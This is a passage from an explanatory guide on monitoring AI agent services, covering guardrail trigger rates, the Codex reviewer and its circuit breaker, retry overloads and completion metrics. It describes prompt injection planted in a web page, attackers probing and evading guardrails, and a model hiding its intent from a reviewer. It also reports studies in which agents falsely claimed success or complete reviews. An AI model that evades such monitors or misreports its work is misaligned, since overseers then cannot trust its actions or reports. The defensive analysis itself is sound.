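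Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows the same effect with real software. It works inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. That is 0.97% of reviews, or 0.07% of all actions. If a tighter sandbox sent twice as many ordinary actions to review, denials would double to 14, even though neither the reviewer nor the users had changed. The network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* requires approval for unfamiliar domains, so a team that starts using a new supplier's website will also generate extra reviews. When too many mundane actions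 need review, OpenAI's guide *Auto-review* recommends fixing the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

During a partial release, comparing trigger rates on the old and new guardrail versions is reliable only if the software assigns sessions to versions at random. If it assigns whole accounts and splits them evenly, four hostile accounts have a 1 in 16 chance of all landing on the new version.

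When every session moves to the new version at once, Wrenfield can replay the blocked requests through the old one. Requests that only the new version blocks suggest that the release caused the rise, while requests that both versions block suggest that the traffic changed. The replay requires the stored text, and several runs of each request if verdicts vary between runs.

Novelty of the text takes more work to measure. A simple method strips out names, dates and booking numbers and looks for exact matches. A more flexible one uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Either way, there are two comparisons to make, one among the blocked requests themselves and one with the previous month's traffic:

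| Cause | Extra triggers compared with one another | Compared with last month's requests | Usual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | Many wordings of one aim | Unlike most of them | Few accounts, or many new ones |
| Stricter or broken guardrail | Varied, apart from whatever the rule reacts to | Like requests that used to pass | Many accounts |
| New legitimate work | Similar in purpose | Unlike most of them | One large customer, or many |
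| Agent retrying | Nearly identical within a session | Like ordinary requests | Sessions that need the refused action |

Hostile requests and new legitimate work look alike in both text comparisons. Someone has to read a sample to tell them apart.

### 200 extra triggers from four accounts

Suppose four accounts each set off a guardrail in 50 sessions within the hour. The average account starts 2.5 sessions an hour, so each of the four is at least 20 times as active as average. If the normal 100 triggers come from 25 other accounts, the number of accounts with a trigger rises only from 25 to 29.

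If the guardrail had begun firing on random sessions, the 200 extra triggers would have come from about 195 of the 4,000 accounts. They came from only four, which rules out random misfiring but doesn't prove hostility. A corporate customer might run a script that resubmits every blocked request, but the script would send the same text each time, whereas a person probing the guardrail changes the wording and keeps the aim. At Wrenfield, the rule on other customers' bookings blocked 200 differently worded attempts to get someone else's itinerary, so the operator should treat them as an attack.

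Attackers set off many triggers because they can't see what a guardrail will block and have to find out by trial and error. If each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the guardrail refuses (1 − p)/p attempts on average before the first success. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the Codex reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. At that rate, an attacker would be refused about 142 times on average before getting through once. Against a guardrail that blocks 90% of attempts, the average is nine refusals, few enough to go unnoticed among Wrenfield's usual 100. Someone trying to get past a guardrail is therefore easier to spot when the guardrail is better. Real attackers learn from each refusal and would need fewer attempts than this calculation suggests.

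Each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success, so by the time the guardrail has refused 200 attempts, there is a 75% chance that at least one other has got through. The most important sessions to review next from these four accounts are therefore the ones in which no guardrail fired.

### 200 extra triggers from 200 accounts after a release

Now suppose the 200 extra triggers come from 200 different accounts and begin six minutes after Wrenfield ships a new version of its input guardrail. That is close to the 195 accounts expected if the guardrail blocks requests regardless of who sends them.

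The timing is good evidence only because the gap is so short. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine releases of Codex's command-line program from 27 October to 18 November. On 15 of those 23 days, a release had come out that day or in the two days before, so an unrelated rise would often start within a couple of days of a release. But the ten minutes after each release add up to at most 0.3% of the period, so an unrelated rise would rarely start in one of them.

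A release can also change a guardrail without anyone noticing. The full changelog for Codex version 0.170.0 lists three changes to the reviewer (named Guardian in OpenAI's code), but the highlights don't mention it. The entry for version 0.169.1 has no details. An operator who relies on the highlights could rule out a guardrail change too early, which is another reason to record the guardrail's version in every guardrail span.

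A spike across many accounts can still be an attack. One person could have opened all 200 accounts, and the accounts' ages and payment details may reveal this. Or someone may have planted instructions in a hotel's description, so that the guardrail blocks the session of every traveller whose agent reads it. The 200 customers would then have done nothing wrong. Wrenfield can check for this by recording whether the blocked text came from a user's message or a tool result, and from which page. If nearly every session that opened one hotel's page triggered the guardrail, and other sessions stayed at 1%, the page caused the spike and the timing of the release was a coincidence.

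In this case the blocked text comes from the users' own messages, the accounts are months old, and the requests concern visas, seats and invoices. The old version lets 190 of the 200 through, which is enough evidence for Wrenfield to roll the release back.

The pattern could be less clear a few hours later. If blocked travellers kept retrying and each triggered the guardrail in four sessions, 200 extra triggers would come from only 50 accounts. A bad release can therefore look more like a few persistent users as the day goes on, so the number of accounts in the first few minutes is better evidence of the cause than the number at the end of the day.

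### Mechanical rises at OpenAI

*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an independent blog post by Vaughan, reports that Codex version 0.144.0, released on 9 July 2026, had a new prompt for its guardrail reviewer that led it to flag routine work. The reviewer treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, the publishing of software packages as a supply-chain attack, and scripts that replace old passwords and keys as attempts to steal them. OpenAI released version 0.144.2 on 13 July and said in the release note, which Vaughan quotes, that it had restored the earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour after a "prompting regression". The quoted sentence confirms the fault and the rollback but names no blocked actions, so the examples rest on Vaughan's account.

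The rollback covered the policy, the request format and the tool behaviour, so comparing the two versions would show that something in the release was at fault, but not which component. To find out, an engineer would have to replay the denied actions, changing one component at a time.

Comparing the old and new prompts on a sample of real traffic would catch an error this large, although Vaughan is right that no test suite can guarantee that a new prompt improves a classifier in every respect. Suppose one in twenty reviewed actions is an upload to a private repository. In a sample of 720 reviews, a prompt that wrongly denies all of these uploads would raise denials from 7 to about 43.

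Complaints from the same days had more than one cause. Codex has a separate classifier for dangerous cybersecurity work, and Vaughan counts at least ten substantive reports of false positives from it between April and July. A user filed one of them on 11 July, while the faulty reviewer prompt was in use, about legitimate defensive work on a local repository. Sorting complaints only by date would have wrongly attributed that report to the release.

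The cybersecurity classifier had caused trouble in February that is harder to count, because the agent keeps answering and no error appears. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automated monitors detect suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, they route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user reports that Codex became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the responding model in a record from 12 February. A bug had apparently led OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse.

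An operator can count the traces in which the responding model differs from the one requested. A supplier's reroute would have appeared in that count before it appeared on Wrenfield's guardrail dashboard, since none of Wrenfield's own guardrails had fired. But each mismatch should be checked, because the responding model's name may simply include a date that the requested name lacks.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on single requests in most cases. With account checks, when a guardrail flags an account by mistake, all of that account's later requests may count as triggers. A bug that wrongly flags four busy accounts would then produce hundreds of triggers, the same pattern as the attack on Wrenfield. Reading the requests would distinguish the bug from an attack, because most of the requests affected by the bug would be ordinary.

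On 29 July 2026, users of OpenAI's developer interface began to get more "invalid_prompt" errors than usual. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an investigation from 00:55, a mitigation by 01:39 and full recovery at 02:20. It gives no cause. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026), a page from an outside monitoring service, adds that the times are in UTC and that the incident affected Chat Completions, one of the interfaces through which programs call the models. Pingoru detected the incident at 02:20, when it was already over, so an operator who waited for that alert could have spent the 85 minutes since OpenAI's investigation began looking for the fault in their own system.

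The error code "invalid_prompt" comes from a guardrail. In the forum thread *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a user pasted a full error reply containing the code and a message that the prompt had been flagged for possibly breaching OpenAI's usage policy. Another thread, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy*, contains the same code and message from August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.

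The policy message was an unreliable sign of a harmful prompt long before the July incident. The user in the older thread got it with o1-mini, but the same prompt worked for a friend using the same model. In *Databricks AI_QUERY fails with certain OpenAI models*, a user of the data platform Databricks sometimes got the message after asking for the capital of the United Kingdom.

The error is also easy to misclassify because its type is "invalid_request_error". In the Databricks case it came with status code 400, which usually means the caller sent a malformed request. If Wrenfield's software logs it as a failure, the completion rate falls while the trigger rate stays at 1%, and engineers may look for a bug in their own code. Wrenfield should count the error as a guardrail firing and label it as the supplier's.

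A low rate of wrong flags is enough to raise the count. A Wrenfield session contains nine calls to the model, one before each of the eight tool calls and one for the final reply. If the supplier wrongly flags a share q of calls at random, the share of sessions affected is 1 − (1 − q)⁹. A q of only 0.22% would add 200 affected sessions an hour, or 2% of all sessions.

### Repeated refusals and the Codex circuit breaker

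Codex uses a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops a process after a set number of failures or refusals, to interrupt agents that keep proposing a refused action. According to OpenAI, it stops a turn (the agent's work on one user message) after 3 denials in a row or 10 denials within the last 50 reviews of that turn, and the user sees a warning. In the earlier example of 100 Wrenfield sessions with 50 refusals each, stopping each session at the third refusal would cut total refusals from 5,000 to 300.

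The two conditions cover different behaviour. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless actions with forbidden ones could avoid three in a row indefinitely. If it repeats a pattern of two denials and one approval, it reaches its tenth denial at the 14th review, and the other condition stops it. An agent that is denied only on every sixth review never meets either condition, because any 50 consecutive reviews contain at most nine denials.

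In normal use the breaker should almost never trip. If the reviewer denied 0.97% of actions at random, three denials in a row would take 1.1 million reviews on average. Real denials cluster, since one awkward task can produce several, but a sudden group of trips across many users would be a strong sign of trouble. A faulty reviewer that denied 30% of actions would reach ten denials after about 33 reviews. To tell a faulty reviewer from an agent that keeps attempting denied actions, the operator would need to split the trips by reviewer version and by action.

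Codex also tries to prevent retries before the breaker is needed. After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative or ask the user. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the agent found a safer path after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

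Users can overrule a denial for one retry of the exact action, though the reviewer checks the request again and may still refuse it. OpenAI monitors these overrides along with the approval and rejection rates, the added delay and the commands that the reviewer flags most often. Overrides are particularly useful for spotting a guardrail that has become too strict. If denials triple and users overrule most of the new ones, they probably think those denials are mistaken. Wrenfield has no override option, but complaints about blocked requests could serve the same purpose.

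A reviewer can also fail to answer in time. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that Codex then blocks the action, so a timeout has the same effect on the user as a denial. But OpenAI reports the two separately, and Codex tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without that distinction, the agent might abandon a harmless plan because a server was overloaded.

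The distinction matters just as much when counting triggers. Suppose Wrenfield's action check times out in 200 sessions an hour, and the software blocks the actions and logs them as ordinary blocks. The dashboard shows 300 triggers, as it would during an attack, although the guardrail flagged a problem in only 100 of those sessions. A separate "no verdict" label would immediately identify the other 200 as timeouts.

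The Codex breaker counts within one turn, so a hostile user can reset the count by sending a new message. The four accounts at Wrenfield opened a new session for each attempt, so none would have tripped it. Catching them requires a count per account across several sessions.

### Attackers who provoke false positives

An attacker may want to trigger the guardrail. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2024 paper, examined attackers who provoke false positives to deny service to legitimate users. The planted hotel description would work this way even if its instructions never took control of an agent. If the text reliably triggers the guardrail, nobody can book that hotel through Wrenfield, an outcome that a competitor of the hotel might want.

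Suppliers' penalties can also let one user disrupt the service for others. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process, introduced with GPT-5, in which an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI treats Wrenfield as one organisation, so a traveller who kept putting forbidden questions to the booking agent could endanger the service for the other 3,999 accounts. In *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a developer asked whether any malicious user could get a developer's whole account suspended.

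OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that the developer sends with every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents it as a way to trace abuse to one person and make it less likely that one user's misuse disrupts everyone else's access. The identifier is optional, but without it, the 200 attempts from four accounts would all appear to the supplier to come from Wrenfield.

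The identifier reduces the damage, but it can also lead to innocent users being blocked. In high-confidence cases, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely and says it cannot currently unblock one. If Wrenfield used a single identifier for each corporate customer, one employee, or an intruder using that employee's login, could get the whole company blocked. Using one identifier per traveller would limit the block to one person. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity, so attempts to read other people's itineraries would probably not lead to a block.

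Milder measures can also affect a whole account. An OpenAI help page explains that a high volume of potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can lead to additional checks on every request from an account to certain GPT-5.6 models. Responses may then take longer, even for unrelated requests, and new risky activity can extend the period. Wrenfield could therefore see a general slowdown caused by a few hostile users. OpenAI notes that its automated notices do not by themselves mean it has found a violation, so a rise in them should prompt an investigation rather than suspensions.

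This kind of attack produces counts similar to those of a fault. Triggers rise across many innocent accounts, the completion rate falls, and the blocked requests look ordinary. An analyst can tell the two apart by looking for something the blocked sessions share that honest traffic doesn't explain, such as one page they all read, or a small group of accounts whose flagged requests came just before the supplier's restrictions.

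### When triggers fall

A fall in triggers can be more serious than a rise, because a guardrail that has stopped working blocks nobody, so users don't complain. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of its Moderation API, which developers use to check text for harmful content. The outage lasted from 09:00 UTC on 1 November to 21:20 on 2 November, a little over 36 hours. OpenAI does not give the share of requests that failed.

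Suppose Wrenfield's input guardrail depends on this service and normally accounts for 40 of the 100 triggers an hour. If the service stops completely and Wrenfield's software lets unchecked messages through, triggers fall to 60. That is two standard deviations below the mean but still above the lower limit of 40, so the single-hour detector does not raise an alert. A CUSUM for falls would take about four hours to raise one. If only half the checks fail, triggers fall to 80 and the CUSUM would take about ten hours.

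Counting verdicts is much faster. Wrenfield expects 10,000 input verdicts an hour, one per session, and would see within minutes that half or all of them were missing. The count also explains why the same outage can look like a quiet day at one company and an enormous attack at another. If the software is set to block unchecked messages and log them as triggers, a failure of half the checks produces 5,000 false triggers an hour, whereas software set to let those messages through records fewer triggers than usual.

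Triggers also fall when an attacker finds wording that gets past the guardrail. Suppose the four hostile accounts stop setting off the guardrail at three o'clock, and the total drops from 300 to 100. If the accounts have become inactive, the attack may be over. But if they still start 50 sessions an hour, and those sessions now complete, Wrenfield should assume that the attack has succeeded until someone has read the sessions. An alert should therefore stay open until somebody can explain why the count fell.

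Attackers may also avoid adding to the number of denials by moving to actions that no guardrail checks or by misleading a guardrail into approving their requests. The Codex reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make an escalation request look benign. In their tests, people and AI systems attacking the reviewer also misled it into approving commands.

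Finally, a guardrail can return every verdict on time without the information it needs. Lin's *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* describes such a bug in the Codex reviewer. If the user's messages alone exceeded the space allowed for them, the software replaced the entire transcript with a short placeholder. The reviewer could then lose the recent tool call and result that explained the action under review, especially when that action needed network access. Counting verdicts would not reveal the bug, because none were missing. Scripted test requests with known answers could, but only if some came at the end of a conversation long enough to exceed the limit.

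## Tool timeouts and falling completion rates

When the flight search gives Wrenfield's agent no answer within ten seconds, the software records a timeout and stops waiting. The record shows only that the limit passed. The search may be slow or dead, the call may be stuck in a queue, or this kind of search may simply need eleven seconds. The calls that still succeed help to tell these causes apart:

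| Cause of the timeouts | Calls that still succeed | Effect of a quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tool | Nearly all take longer than usual | Little |
| Dead tool | None | None |
| Overloaded queue | Times lengthen as calls arrive faster | Times return to normal |
| Limit set too short | Simple searches are as fast as ever, and many long ones finish just under ten seconds | Little |

An engineer can test whether the time limit is too short by letting a small sample of searches run for thirty seconds. If most of the searches that pass the limit return a good answer after eleven or twelve seconds, the limit is causing the timeouts.

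A timeout also doesn't show whether the tool acted. The airline may have changed the booking even though its reply was lost, so a second attempt could buy a second seat. Wrenfield should look up the booking before retrying, or send an identifier with each request so the airline can recognise a repeat. Searches change nothing, so the software can repeat them without checking.

### Why the slowest calls change first

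A slowdown that affects few calls is hard to see in the average. Suppose hotel searches take 0.9 seconds on average and 99% of them finish within 2.5 seconds (the 99th percentile). Then the connection to one hotel chain, which serves 2% of the searches, slows to 8 seconds. The average rises only to 1.04 seconds and the median hardly moves, but the 99th percentile jumps to 8 seconds. No extra calls have timed out yet, but if the connection slows to just over 10 seconds, all of that chain's searches will time out.

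A high percentile of latency is unreliable when it is calculated from too few calls. A tool with 8,000 calls an hour has 80 above the 99th percentile, but a tool with 100 calls an hour has only one, so a single slow call can change the figure.

Queues can turn a small rise in load into a large rise in timeouts. The textbook model has one server, calls that arrive at random at an average rate λ, and service times that vary at random around an average that lets the server handle μ calls in the same period. For λ below μ,

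```
average time     = 1 / (μ − λ)
P(time > limit)  = e^( −(μ − λ) × limit )
```

Suppose the flight search receives 8,000 calls an hour and can handle 9,900. It answers in 1.9 seconds on average, and 0.5% of calls exceed the ten-second timeout. If a busy morning raises calls by 10%, to 8,820 an hour, the average rises to 3.3 seconds and 5% of calls time out.

### Compounding and retries

If the timeout rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the share of Wrenfield's eight-call sessions that contain a timeout rises from 3.9% to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Longer sessions are more likely to contain a timeout, and even at the 0.5% rate, 22% of 50-call sessions have at least one.

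Retries prevent most of this damage if each attempt fails independently. With a 5% timeout rate and three tries per call, 0.0125% of calls fail on every try, affecting only 0.1% of sessions. But if the search is down, all three tries fail, and the traveller waits thirty seconds before learning that it failed.

The number of requests multiplies when several layers of software retry. Suppose the model proposes a failed search up to three times, Wrenfield's software sends each proposal up to three times, and the supplier's gateway tries its database up to three times for each of those. One search can then become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database requests. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number is (1 − p²⁷)/(1 − p):

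| Database requests that fail | Average requests per search |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

The extra load is negligible while the database is working, but peaks when the database can least handle it. Wrenfield's dashboard counts only the agent's own tool calls, so it would show three timeouts for the 27 requests.

Such chains are common. An article in the software engineering magazine ACM Queue gives the example of the Hadoop file system. It depends on a coordination service, ZooKeeper, which depends on the domain name system. Each has its own timeouts and retries, so delays can cascade.

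A caller's time limit also has to allow for retries by the service it calls. If the gateway allows its database three tries of ten seconds each, but Wrenfield waits only ten seconds for the gateway, Wrenfield times out and retries while the gateway still has two tries left. The supplier then processes the same search twice.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a tool overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gives a framework for such cases, which it calls metastable failures. It describes them as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

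The flight search shows how one starts. Suppose Wrenfield's software tries each search up to three times, and the supplier keeps working on calls that Wrenfield has given up on. The supplier's database freezes for one minute, during which 133 new searches arrive and retries bring the queue to 333 calls. After the database recovers, it needs two minutes to clear them, so new searches time out and the software retries each one twice. This turns 8,000 searches an hour into 24,000 calls, far above the capacity of 9,900. The queue keeps growing, and nearly every search times out even though the database is working again.

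This continues until fewer than 3,300 searches arrive an hour, a third of the capacity, which may not happen before night. Below that level the system is stable and recovers from any temporary overload. From there up to about 8,400 searches an hour, in this simple model, the system is vulnerable, which means it works normally until something such as a freeze starts the spiral. Above 8,400, the timeouts of an ordinary busy hour generate enough retries to start the spiral without a freeze. Wrenfield normally runs only 5% below that upper limit.

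Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache answering 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from hundreds of public incident reports and one case inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors and latent bugs made up about 45% of the triggers. Load spikes appeared in about 35% of incidents, and 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. Outages typically lasted four to ten hours, the longest over three days. By the study's count, metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. The public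 reports cover only outages serious enough to publish, and many lack detail, so the study can't show how common smaller cases are.

Wrenfield can recognise a metastable failure by counting attempts per search. If the supplier announces a recovery but timeouts stay high and the software still makes nearly three attempts per search, retries are probably sustaining the overload. Waiting won't end it, so Wrenfield has to send fewer calls, by spacing out its retries or turning some requests away. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues propose finding the vulnerable range in advance by combining queueing models, simulators and emulated services.

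### Which sessions count as completed

Whether timeouts lower the completion rate depends on the test for completion. Wrenfield's check of its booking system needs a deadline and a rule for partial work before it can settle every session. A session is completed if, within 30 minutes of its start, the booking system holds every change the user asked for. Applied to some hard cases, the test gives these results:

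| Case | Completed? | Separate label |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves before anything has changed | No | Abandoned |
| The user leaves after the flight has changed | Yes | Abandoned |
| The session is still running after ten minutes | Undecided | Running |
| The agent refuses a refund that the fare rules forbid | No | Correct refusal |
| The agent changes the flight but not the hotel | No | Partial |
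| The agent reports success, but nothing has changed | No | False success |
| The change is in place, but the agent never stops | Yes | Not closed |

Correct refusals lower the completion rate even though the agent did its job. On the day an airline cancels its flights, 200 extra travellers ask for refunds that the rules forbid. If the other sessions complete at the usual rate of 90%, the overall rate drops to 88.2%, below the binomial limit of 89.1%, although the service is working properly. Counting refusals as completions would be worse, because a broken guardrail that blocked everyone would then produce a 100% completion rate.

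Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, also had to decide whether to count refusals as failures when they asked 12 models to review sets of files. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks. The researchers judged it on the other two, because counting the refusals as failed reviews would have mixed up unwillingness with poor work.

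Research on agents in physical or simulated surroundings has found that some keep going after they reach their goal. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, usually continuing to navigate instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4 such episodes. An operator who measured completion by counting reports would have missed about half of InternVL3.5-38B's successes.

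*CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, handles this by recording the agent's claim separately from an independent check. It counts a claim of success on a failed attempt as an overclaim, and the reverse as an underclaim. Attempts without a claim are grouped separately, because a budget limit can end the run before the agent makes one. Wrenfield could copy this scheme with little effort, since it already has the closing message and the booking record.

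### Reports of success without the work

Agents falsely report success often enough to distort a completion rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs from a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Of 1,797 airline runs, 1,404 succeeded. In 45% of the 393 failures, the agent told the customer it had done the work. If every successful run ended with a similar claim, an operator who relied on closing messages would have reported a completion rate of 88% instead of the true 78%.

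False success made up 48% of failures in the retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one such domain and that domain may differ from the others in other ways.

A false report of success can also conceal a tool failure. In a run from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during a Gmail clean-up and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. If Wrenfield's agent did the same after timeouts, a completion rate based on its own reports would stay at 90% even as the timeout rate rose.

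Agents also overclaim on feasible tasks without any pressure. Smyth and colleagues chose files that fitted within each model's input limit, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

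Successful intermediate steps can make a false report more convincing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". Every step would have looked successful in a trace, but the agent had pushed to a branch in the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

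### Finding silent failures in traces

The most reliable check compares the agent's claim with a record of the outcome, such as the one in Wrenfield's booking system. Smyth and colleagues had no such record for file reviews, so they used the tool calls to work out which files the agent had opened, then gave a judge model that list and the agent's report.

A judge that sees only the session does much worse. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. Some of the models were already old by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

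A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms. At Wrenfield, that would mean 1,000 flagged sessions an hour, which is too many for people to read but suitable for an automatic lookup. The classifier also transfers poorly. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class raised a simple version to between 0.79 and 0.83.

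Other detectors use the pattern of steps in a run. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues collected traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They labelled a trace as anomalous if it contained an error, left the path that an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 98% accuracy on the first assistant and 95% on the second. A method that learned only from normal traces reached 96% and 90%.

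These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Repetition was part of the definition of an anomaly, and the numbers of steps and tools were among the most informative features, so the detectors partly relearned the labelling rule. That rule would also label the Wrenfield session anomalous in which the flight search timed out and then worked on the second try. Anomalies also made up most of the traces, a far higher share than in normal traffic. On the writing assistant, the best classifier's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of normal traces. At that rate, if 5% of Wrenfield's sessions failed silently, only about 30% of the classifier's flags would be right.

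The failed runs that Pathak and colleagues' detectors missed took a short, wrong path with no loops or errors. Omissions are hard to detect for a similar reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, so the paper compares each step with a reference built from successful runs. Wrenfield could find a forgotten hotel change without such a reference by checking the booking system.

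### Completion rates for long tasks

Most Wrenfield sessions end within about a minute, and a 30-minute deadline delays the completion rate only slightly. But suppose the 500 group bookings an hour take up to four hours because hotels have to confirm the rooms, and for simplicity suppose they all start on the hour. Normally 20% have completed after one hour, 52% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. A bad release at noon halves all these figures, and the affected sessions hang.

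A dashboard that waits for the four-hour deadline shows no problem until 4 p.m. A rate calculated only from sessions that have ended would look normal for even longer.

Comparing sessions of the same age is much faster. By 1 p.m., 50 of the 500 noon sessions have completed instead of the usual 100. The binomial standard deviation is about 9, so the shortfall of 50 is already more than five standard deviations.

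To combine sessions that started at different times, an operator can adapt the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics. For each hour of age, it divides the completions by the number of sessions that had not completed earlier and are old enough to have lived through that hour. At 3 p.m. the calculation looks like this:

| Hour of age | Sessions not yet completed | Completions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
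| First | 1,500, started at noon, 1 and 2 p.m. | 150 | 10% |
| Second | 900, started at noon and 1 p.m. | 160 | 17.8% |
| Third | 370, started at noon | 60 | 16.2% |

The estimated share completed within three hours is 1 − 0.900 × 0.822 × 0.838, or 38%, half the usual 76%. Dividing all completions by all starts would give 25%, but that figure depends heavily on how recently the sessions began.

Sessions that have already failed should stay in the second column. Removing them could hide the fault, because it amounts to assuming that they would have completed as often as the rest.

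### Two faults at Anthropic

Some faults barely change any of these counts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

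The other two bugs affected how the software chose each token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes excluded the most probable token, but its behaviour changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's checks combined benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a first release to a small group. They missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic began to deploy the routing fix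 on 4 September. On 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic closed the incident in its status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025).

Suppose such a bug affected 0.8% of Wrenfield's sessions and halved their chance of completing. The completion rate would fall from 90% to 89.6%, which is within the hourly limit. Because real traffic has a wider spread, a CUSUM would need more than ten hours to detect the drop. But among the 80 affected sessions, completions would fall from 72 to 36, a shift of 13 standard deviations. Only the model's supplier can make that comparison, because no one else knows which server answered. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

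The fault of 26 and 27 March 2026 was easier to see. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes it to a network problem that disrupted communication between parts of the system that serves Anthropic's models. Anthropic opened the incident at 06:59 UTC on 27 March and reported errors on a second model, Sonnet 4.6, at 11:21. At 13:34 it described the Opus 4.6 error rate, around 0.4%, as "still high". The rate returned to its baseline by 13:40. Anthropic listed the incident as ending at 16:30, after it had moved the affected work to healthy infrastructure.

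An error rate of 0.4% per model call is high for an agent, because with nine calls per session and no retries, 3.5% of Wrenfield's sessions would have at least one error.

Anthropic had closed a similar incident a few hours earlier. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) records errors on the same two models from 21:56 UTC on 26 March to 00:49. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for MCP calls* (2026) records another 15 minutes of errors that evening in calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic dates the network problem to 26 and 27 March, but the later failures began at 06:59 UTC on 27 March, when it was still 26 March in California, so the dates don't show whether the problem also caused the evening's errors. An operator who stopped monitoring at 00:49 would have faced new failures about six hours later.

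### Attacks that use up resources

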